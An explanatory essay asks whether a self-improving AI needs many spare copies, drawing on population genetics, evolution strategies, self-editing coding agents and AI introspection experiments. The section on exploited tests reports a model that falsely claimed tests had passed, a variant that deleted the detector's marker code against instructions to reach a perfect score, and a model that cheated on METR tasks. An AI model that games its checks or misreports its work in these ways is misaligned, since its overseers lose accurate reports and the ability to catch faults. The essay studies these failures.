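*N* is again the population size. *C* measures how unequally the members reproduce, and *k* is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 where both parents face selection. A population can approach this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that a single type takes over at once, the factor *N* disappears and the population gains just one bit per unit of *C*. Keeping one winner and deleting the rest is the strongest selection possible, so it uses a large number of copies inefficiently. It makes almost no use of the information in the losers' scores about which changes helped a little.

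Evolution also has to preserve what it has already found. If each site in a genome has a chance μ of being miscopied, the chance that a copy of *L* sites contains no errors is about e^(−μ*L*). When μ is one in a thousand, about 37% of copies with 1,000 sites are perfect, but only about one in 22,000 copies with 10,000 sites are. The chemist Manfred Eigen concluded that selection can maintain only about 1/μ sites, a limit called the error threshold, beyond which errors build up faster than selection removes them. Hledík and colleagues report that Watkins showed that a population of *N* organisms without recombination can maintain at most around ln(*N*)/μ bits, so increasing the population from a thousand to a million only doubles the limit.

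Computers copy files almost perfectly, so accidental errors are not a concern for an AI. The threshold still matters for the changes it makes on purpose. If each blind change has a 10% chance of breaking something important, a variant with 50 changes has only a 0.5% chance of breaking nothing important. Blind variation therefore has to take small steps, which keeps σ small. Boudry and Friederich note that technology can instead advance by large leaps, because engineers partly understand what they build and can predict some of the effects of a change.

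### What a spare gene is good for

When a cell duplicates its DNA, it occasionally copies a gene twice, and its descendants then carry a spare copy. *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma* (Tomanek, 2024) explains why this might be useful. A gene that changes to perform a new task may no longer perform its old one. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed that duplication solves this problem, because one copy keeps performing the old task while the other can accumulate mutations that would otherwise be fatal, until it gains a new function.

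Harmful mutations are far more common than useful ones, so the spare copy will probably break long before it gains a new function.

Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, tested the idea on a gene for a protein that glows. They gave some *E. coli* two working copies of the gene and others one working copy and one disabled copy, so that both groups had the same amount of DNA. In each of five generations, they mutated the genes and kept the brightest cells. They kept 60% of the cells in the first generation, 1% in the second and 0.01% after that.

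The spare copy did protect the cells. After the first round of mutations, 74% of the cells with one working gene had stopped glowing, compared with 59% of those with two. Populations with two genes also became more varied and combined useful mutations earlier. But Mihajlovic and colleagues found that, relative to their starting brightness, these populations had not brightened any faster. One copy had usually broken, with 38% of the cells carrying an inactive copy after one generation and 81% after four.

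An AI can protect its original better than these bacteria could. Mutations hit both copies of the gene, and a cell kept glowing as long as either copy worked, so selection did little to protect the other. An AI can leave the original untouched, test every altered copy separately and restore a broken one from a backup, so a spare copy gives it all the safety that Ohno had in mind. But that safety doesn't speed up the slow part, which is finding useful changes.

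### A slope for every weight

Neural networks improve mainly by gradient descent, a training procedure that nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss *L*. This is a third method, different from the two discussed so far, which were understanding a system and trying changes blindly.

Finding those directions by experiment would take far more computation. One could raise a single weight slightly, run the model again, record the change in the loss, put the weight back and go on to the next. A model with *n* weights would need *n* + 1 runs for one small step, or about a billion runs if it had a billion weights.

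Backpropagation gets the same information from a single pass forwards through the network and one backwards. It relies on the chain rule from calculus. If a weight *w* affects a quantity *x* in one layer, *x* affects *y* in the next, and *y* affects the loss, then

∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*y* · ∂*y*/∂*x* · ∂*x*/∂*w*

The first two factors are the same for every weight that acts through *x*, so the program computes them once and reuses them. It works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and gets all *n* slopes with roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs, however large *n* is.

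Blind selection is far less efficient than following the gradient. In a space with *n* dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. A random step typically changes the loss by only about 1/√*n* as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the loss worse. With a billion weights, √*n* is about 31,600. Keeping the best of 1,000 random steps multiplies the typical gain by 3.24, but that is still only about a ten-thousandth of the gain from one gradient step, which takes as much compute as three runs of the model.

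A gradient meets part of the definition of self-understanding, because it predicts how a very small change to any weight would affect the loss. But it doesn't explain why a weight matters, and it leaves out every ability that the loss doesn't measure. So an AI that can train a network can improve it without knowing what the weights compute and without large numbers of spare copies.

Backpropagation needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the weights change. A count of correct answers is hard to use directly because it stays the same for most tiny changes and then jumps. Developers handle such scores with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely. Developers can't compute a useful slope for replacing the training program with a better one, so they mostly have to improve its design by trial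 and error.

### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that do without backpropagation altogether. They apply random changes to the weights, like blind variation, but they combine the results instead of keeping a winner. One round with *N* copies of a model with *n* weights works as follows:

1. The program makes copy number *j* by adding a small random number to every weight. If θ stands for the full list of weights, the copy has weights θ + *c* · ε*ⱼ*, where ε*ⱼ* is a list of *n* random numbers and *c* sets their size.
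2. Each copy attempts the task and receives a reward *Rⱼ*.
3. The program converts the rewards into standard deviations above or below the average of the batch, *Zⱼ*.
4. It moves the original towards the changes that did well and away from those that did badly, with a learning rate η:

   θ(new) = θ(old) + η · (1/*N*) · Σ *Zⱼ* · ε*ⱼ*, summed over all *N* copies

The update here combines a little information from every copy, much as recombination does, and poor copies contribute as much as good ones. When *n* is much larger than *N*, the combined step points towards the gradient about √*N* times as strongly as a single random step. For 1,000 copies, that factor is about 32, compared with 3.24 for keeping only the best copy.

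A factor of 32 is still tiny next to a billion weights. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), researchers long assumed that the method could not work on large language models. Earlier projects had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune models with up to eight billion weights, with only 30 copies per round.

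Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, by training seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points with evolution strategies, 18 with PPO and 21 with GRPO. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, went from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies, while reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to at most 0.5%. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth as many practice attempts as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

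In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned a good reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even without the penalty. The researchers suspect the reason is that evolution strategies reward a group of slightly different models together, and a trick that works only for one exact set of weights does badly in the others.

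The copies also need little memory. The program can add random numbers to the weights in place, run the test, and then subtract the same numbers. It only has to store the seed that generated them, plus a small amount of working memory. An AI that is short of hardware can therefore test all 30 variants one after another on one machine without storing 30 models, though this takes longer than testing them in parallel.

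By the arithmetic above, the combined step from 30 copies of a model with a billion weights should have only about one part in 6,000 of its length along the gradient. Qiu and colleagues don't claim to know why 30 copies are still enough, but they suggest that it may have to do with the low "intrinsic dimensionality" of language models. A trained model may need to change in only a few directions to learn a new task, and random movement in the other directions may do little harm.

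Later work supports the idea that the number of copies was never the main obstacle. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) asked why some researchers had managed with a single random change per step while others needed about 30. They traced most of the difference to the reward. Those who needed only one change used a graded score, based on the probability the model gives to the right answer. With a reward that only records right or wrong, two copies often tie, and a tie provides no information. The third step of the procedure also causes a problem when there are only two copies, because it turns any difference in reward, however small, into the same full-sized difference. When Cho and Han left that step out, two copies were enough to improve models with up to seven billion weights on school mathematics and on sorting questions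 by type, though they don't claim that two will always be enough.

All these models had already learned from huge amounts of text by gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) also tried evolution strategies for that first stage of training and found that it needed large populations. Small populations can evidently adjust a capable model, but nobody has shown that they can create one. The evidence from Countdown is also narrow, because each test takes little time and a program can check the answer instantly.

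### Faster rounds and better proposals

The breeder's equation can now give a rough idea of what is worth more to a self-improving AI. Let *d* be the average harm done by a proposed change. Over a fixed period, the total gain is roughly

number of rounds × (*i* × *h* × σ − *d*)

Take an AI that tests 100 variants per round with a perfect test and has time for ten rounds. Its changes are blind and lower quality by 2σ on average. Ignoring the fact that improvements become harder to find, the comparison looks like this:

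| Situation | Total gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100 variants per round, ten rounds, average harm 2σ | about 5 |
| The same with twice as many variants per round | about 7.5 |
| The same with rounds that take half as long | about 10 |
| The same with an average harm of 1σ | about 15 |

The AI would need between four and five times as many copies per round to match the effect of halving the generation time, and more than 25 times as many to match the effect of the better proposals. These figures depend on the assumed harm, but the AI would need many more copies in any case, because extra copies act only through *i*, which rises slowly as copies are added.

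The last row doesn't require much understanding. The average change is still harmful, and the AI still can't predict which of its 100 variants will perform best. It only has to avoid some of the worst changes, as a programmer does by reading the error message before editing the code. AI programs that rewrite their own code get this guided variation from a language model.

The second step of the argument from self-understanding therefore leaves out the methods between full understanding and blind trial. Gradients, graded rewards and informed guesses all reduce the number of copies an AI needs. The third step, that selection takes spare capacity, is true, but a shortage of capacity slows selection less than one might think. In the best-of-*N* table, an AI with a tenth of the copies keeps well over half of the gain per round, provided that its changes do little harm on average.

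Long generation times are harder to overcome. An AI can train thirty variants in parallel, but each training run is a sequence of steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Extra chips can shorten the steps only up to a point, so the AI still has to wait for the run to finish.

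## What happens when AI programs rewrite their own code?

Programs that edit their own methods date back to the early 1980s. One of them, Eurisko, stored its rules of thumb as pieces of code, so it could change and test them like anything else it worked on. But *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and threw out unproductive rules. Today a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking, can replace most of that human judgment, and a language model trained on a great deal of code can propose the changes.

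### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, the readable code around its language model. It relies on tests to judge changes, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept only those it could prove worthwhile. The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model's weights stayed frozen, so the agent changed only the scaffold.

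Each iteration produces one new variant:

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
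5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agent writes the code change but does not diagnose its own faults. Zhang and colleagues had o1 do the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the alternatives, and they see no fundamental obstacle to the agent doing it. They also showed o1 the hidden tests for the failed task. They inspected the logs and the code and found no sign that this had led to memorised answers.

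The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If *a* is the share of tasks that an agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

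After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Two iterations ran at a time, so each took a little over eight hours.

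The changes would be familiar to any programmer, and none required knowing what the model's weights compute. One let the agent view a few lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text, instead of rewriting the whole file. Another made the agent try again if its proposed repair changed nothing outside the test files. Later versions produced several solutions and had a language model choose between them.

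The modified agent did no better than what people had already built. OpenHands, a hand-designed open-source agent that uses the same language model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. It is impressive that the loop got from a bare agent to roughly that level in two weeks without a programmer, but many of the ideas it found were already common in other coding agents.

### Where the gain came from

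Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always extend the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
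| No archive: always extend the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the variants improve but the agent that edits them stays the same. This version still gained 19 of the full method's 30 percentage points on SWE-bench. Only the other 11 points can come from the agent getting better at changing itself, which is what makes self-improvement recursive. The difference between the two versions is probably not due to chance, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

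Without an archive, the method barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. That version accepts any child that can still edit code, so one bad change handicaps every agent after it. The rule in the fourth row is closer to keeping only the best agent, and it also did worse than the archive, by 8 to 10 points. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule of always extending the best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

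Guided variation was still quite destructive. A capable model read the log and the code before proposing each change, yet only 41 of the 80 children in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code. In the versions with a fixed editor or no archive, only 26 of 80 could. The full method therefore had more usable variants to choose from, but also more to test. If all 80 children attempted 10 tasks and the 41 survivors attempted 50 more, that makes 2,850 attempts. At the researchers' figure of $350 for 60 tasks, those would cost about $16,600, most of the total bill. The two reduced versions cost about $10,000 each.

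Some of the measured improvement was luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark, a drop that is expected on retesting. The first agent scored about 14% on both.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that discredited SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because some of the tests rejected correct solutions. This matters less for comparing scaffolds around one frozen model than for comparing different models, since every scaffold has the same memorised answers available. The agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although Polyglot was not used to select it.

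The improvements did not always carry over to other language models. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench with a different model raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the Polyglot scaffold, which the loop had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one point when Zhang and colleagues paired it with either of two Claude models. Perhaps it mostly corrected weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

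### An editor that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that decides what to change is fixed. This matters little in coding, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at programming. They therefore put two parts into a single editable program. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. The meta agent chooses what to change, with access to the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of iterations left. In the main experiments, it could not alter the tests or the rule for choosing which earlier versions to modify.

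Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 iterations per run, on two jobs at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics reward design, it writes the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. During the search the robot had to walk forward, whereas the final test required a new rule that would make it raise its body as high as possible. The median scores on the final tests were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

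| Method | Paper review | Robotics reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Without self-improvement (fixed meta agent) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

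The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review makes the improvement look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. There are only two possible answers, so a variant could score about 0.5 by printing "accept" or "reject" at random. Only the last 0.2 or so requires any judgement about papers. For comparison, an existing reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.630.

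The zeros lower in the table are also hard to interpret. With a fixed meta agent, at least three of the five runs ended with a test score of zero. This suggests that the original meta agent was very bad at making edits, and that almost any improvement to it would have helped. A better comparison is with the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand to each job. Hyperagents had the higher median on both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. So the program had learned to direct its own changes about as well as the researchers could. On Polyglot, where the older method already worked, hyperagents performed about as well as that method.

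Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general. They moved them to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and stopped them from changing any further. The measure was

imp@*k* = test score of the best of *k* new task agents − test score of the starting task agent

where a separate set of problems determines which of the *k* agents counts as the best. With 50 attempts, the original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Hyperagents transferred from the earlier runs reached 0.630, with an interval from 0.540 to 0.630. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine again scored 0.0.

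The starting score in this test was also zero because of a formatting failure, which inflates the 0.630. But the original meta agent faced the same failure and typically did not get past it in 50 attempts. The transferred meta agents got past it, and their task agents scored close to the 0.670 of a grader that people had designed for the job.

The meta agents had mostly learned to keep good records. One had written code that stored each version's score and compared the recent average with the older one. It also kept notes for later versions. In one note, it recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step was to combine their strengths. When a later change made the agent accept 94% of papers, the meta agent noted the overcorrection and described a fix.

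The agent understood its own behaviour and code, without any knowledge of its weights, and this partial self-understanding made the search for improvements much more productive. That is fairly strong evidence against the second step of the argument, which assumes the only options are full self-understanding and blind trial.

The hyperagent experiment is much weaker evidence for a fast takeoff. Transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 on the grading job after changing themselves for 200 more iterations. Hyperagents that started from scratch scored 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experience from earlier jobs gave the transferred agents a head start but did not clearly raise their final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

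The frozen language model probably explains part of this levelling off. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) had one frozen model rewrite both its scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it while learning to play text-based games. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play so that longer thinking could not account for any gains. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult sets of games. It did not improve on the hardest game, NetHack, because the model was too weak to get anywhere and the scores gave it almost nothing to learn from.

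Zhou also cites evidence that rewriting a scaffold sometimes does no better than giving the original agent more computing per task, for example by letting it try several times. This may also be true of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because one of the changes it discovered was to make several attempts and choose the best. Its better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Part of its gain may therefore come from using more computing per task rather than using the model more cleverly.

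### Do better-informed changes save variants?

None of these experiments tested blind changes, such as random edits to the agent's code, which would almost certainly have done far worse. The more interesting comparison is between agents that all propose sensible changes but have different amounts of information.

Some of that information concerns which agent to build on. An agent can score well and still be a poor parent, for instance if its code is hard to extend. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore judges a parent by how well its whole family does. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, it adds up the successes *S* and failures *F* of an agent and all its descendants. It then draws a random number for each agent, centred on

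(1 + *S*) / (2 + *S* + *F*)

and extends the agent with the highest number. The numbers vary less for families with more test results, so the program still tries families it knows little about.

Suppose that agent A has solved 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants 40 of 50, while agent B has solved 7 of 10 and its descendants 20 of 50. B itself has the higher score, but A and its descendants have 45 successes in 60 attempts, compared with 27 in 60 for B and its descendants, so the program will usually extend A.

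The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests each variant less than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gave every working variant at least 60 task attempts. It creates a new variant only when the number of variants is no greater than *N*^α, where *N* is the number of task attempts so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.6, for example, 200 attempts allow about 24 variants, or roughly eight attempts each. Pooling results across a family makes it less risky to use so few attempts, because each variant's results are also evidence about its relatives.

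The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this way of choosing parents and adds information about what to change. The earlier systems based each change on a single failed task. Liu and colleagues also let the agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. These comparisons use logs from tests the system has already run, so they need no extra testing.

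A simple model shows why this should help. Suppose that an agent consists of many parts, and that it fails a task whenever one of the parts that the task uses is faulty. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is then

*p* = *s* × (share of the suspected parts that are faulty)

where *s* is the chance of a successful repair once the agent has picked a faulty part. If a failed task uses ten parts and one is faulty, the agent picks the right one a tenth of the time. Now suppose that a second task, which shares only three of those parts, fails because of the same fault. The agent can narrow the search to those three and will be right a third of the time. If every repair of a faulty part succeeds, it now needs three variants on average instead of ten.

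The saving disappears if the two failures have different causes. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the advantage grew as the comparisons became more informative and disappeared when the agent learned nothing new from them.

Liu and colleagues then gave the Huxley and Mendel versions the same language model, the same starting agent, 200 task attempts and 24 new variants each. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley version improved from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel version to 78.3%. On a similar subset of Polyglot, both started at 50.8%, and the Huxley version reached 77.9% and the Mendel version 93.2%. The SWE-bench difference was three tasks and could easily be luck, but the Polyglot difference is larger. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the Mendel scaffold from Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley one lowered it to 13.3%.

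The runs without one of the new comparisons give reason for some caution. Without comparisons between branches, the Mendel version scored only 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley version, even though it still had one more source of information. That may be chance, or comparing an agent's own attempts may help little by itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat these experiments.

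*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage with a different method. Two parents pool their logs, code changes and test results, and each produces a child that can use the whole pool. Weng and colleagues compared this method with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which each agent could learn only from its own record. With 60 variants each, the group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the isolated method 56.7%. With 40 variants each on Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Both methods were switched to a stronger language model partway through, so the comparison is fair, but some of the improvement over time came from the new model.

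The group method repaired a fault in the scaffold in 1.4 iterations on average, while the isolated method took five. The difference in the number of variants may be smaller, because each iteration of the group method produces two.

Both projects avoid the waste of asexual evolution by letting separate lineages share their discoveries. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) describes the lineages of the Darwin Gödel Machine as a tree, since each variant has a single parent, and those of the Mendel version as a graph, since a variant can draw on several lineages. Genes have to physically change places to recombine, but a coding agent can read how a distant relative solved a problem and write its own version of the solution.

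So better-informed changes do seem to lead to better scores from the same number of variants. It's harder to say how many variants they save, because the final scores don't show how many more the less-informed method would have needed to catch up. It might have levelled off and never caught up.

### Guided selection on other programs

A system can also use guided selection on programs other than itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in a 2025 report, starts from a working program and a function that scores it, both supplied by a person. Google's Gemini models read earlier versions and their scores and propose edits. The system runs the edited programs and stores the promising ones in a database as material for the next proposals.

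One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve how Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for placing jobs that, according to Novikov and colleagues, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In another task, it sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

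These are Google's figures for its own system, and the percentages are small. Google would need about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve its training time. But 0.7% of Google's computing capacity is a large amount, probably far more than the search for the new formula used. Like Anthropic's compute multipliers, the formula eased the shortage of spare capacity.

AlphaEvolve had the advantage of good tests. A program can check a new kernel's output and measure how fast the kernel runs. Before using a new scheduling formula on real machines, the engineers could try it in a simulator that replayed past workloads.

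AlphaEvolve also gives a rough indication of how many fewer proposals a better proposer needs. Novikov and colleagues write that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used millions. FunSearch relied on a smaller language model and gave it much less information about the problem. The comparison suggests that the quality of proposals can matter far more than the number of copies, but the two systems did not work under identical conditions, so the ratio of about a thousand does not measure the effect of information alone.

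AlphaEvolve works on other programs, so it is not by itself an example of recursive self-improvement under Zhou and colleagues' definition. But it runs on Gemini, and when it finds a faster kernel, the next Gemini is cheaper to train, which creates a longer loop. Each pass through that loop takes as long as training and releasing a new model, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new variant in hours.

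### When a variant exploits its test

All of these systems keep the variants that score well, which is a problem if a variant can score well without doing the job. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and they had all passed, when it had run none. The researchers wanted the loop to find a fix for this.

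To expose false reports, the scaffold added special markers to its log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating the log. Each variant attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.0, depending on how rarely it made false reports and how consistently it used its tools.

Over 150 iterations, one line of variants made real progress. It improved the records of tool use, tried several remedies, and reached a score of 1.67. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes, by removing the code that wrote the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers in the log to imitate, so the detector found nothing. Zhang and colleagues examined the change and found that the false reports had not stopped.

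When selection is based on the highest score, the exploit only has to appear in one variant out of 150 to be chosen. Making more copies increases the risk, because each copy is another chance to find a flaw in the test.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that this kind of exploitation was more frequent when they left the code visible. This complicates the case for self-understanding. An agent that knows exactly how its score is calculated can find changes that raise it after trying fewer variants, but some of those changes will be improvements and others will be tricks.

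Zhang and colleagues could catch the trick because the change was a few lines of readable code and the archive recorded where it came from. Cheating is harder to deal with when it comes from the model's trained behaviour. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

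The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, and the difference comes entirely from how the tasks were marked. Suppose a self-improving system used such a test to choose between two successors, one slightly more capable and the other slightly more likely to cheat. If the test counted cheated tasks as successes, the system could easily choose the second, which would then propose the next round of changes.

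## Can today's AI systems inspect their own workings?

The agents that rewrote their own code could read every line of it, but their language models did not change. To improve the model itself, an AI could learn about it in two ways. One is introspection, in which the model reports on its own internal states when asked. The other is outside study, in which the AI examines a copy of its weights with the tools researchers use on any network. Introspection would be much easier if it worked, because it only requires asking the model a question.

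### Planting a thought and asking about it

A language model is trained on so many human descriptions of inner life that it can produce a convincing one whether or not it is true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting a known state in the model and asking it what it noticed. His employer, Anthropic, had announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

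The test works on activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change with every word.

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words. The difference, a list of numbers *v*, represents the concept of dust.
2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
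3. On some trials, he added the list to the activations *h* in one layer, with a strength α:

   *h*(new) = *h* + α · *v*

4. A second model graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. This excluded cases in which it noticed the injection only by reading its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they had not simply made it more agreeable. In one failed trial, with the concept of the ocean, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up,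 only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two very large models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers a smaller one, Google's Gemma 3 27B, including a version in which the researchers removed the internal signal for refusing requests. The Qwen and Llama figures below are for the best layer and exclude garbled answers.

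| Model | Detected an injection | Detected it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal signal | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

So the effect is not unique to Claude, but these models detect that something has happened much more often than they can identify it. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly without reliable access to its content, then makes up a plausible answer. Some of the detections are also doubtful. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, injections also led it to claim, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more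 often than that, and the difference between the two rates is better evidence of introspection than the detection rate alone.

The low rates partly reflect a trained habit of saying no. Removing the refusal signal made Gemma about six times as likely to report an injection. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights went from detecting 0.3% of injections to 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%.

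These models may be reacting to anything unusual, not specifically to injected thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these instructions as injected thoughts. When asked to choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no interference, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

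A model can also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pain state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still read it from the model's activations where it formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

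Even a perfect score on these tests would not help an AI much in improving itself. The AI could always name the concept in its current activations, but that would not enable it to identify the weights that produced the concept or predict the effects of changing them.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, the special way people know their own mental states. A person feels her own hunger, while everyone else has to infer it from what she says and does. To test for privileged access in a language model, researchers compare what the model says about itself with what a different model can work out from the same text. If the other model does equally well, the self-report contains only what an outsider could have known.

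*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged which it had used. Other models were given the prompt and the sentence and made the same judgment. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the self-reports followed the style of the sentence, not the actual temperature. After a request for a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature even when the actual one was low, a guess anyone could have made by reading the sentence.

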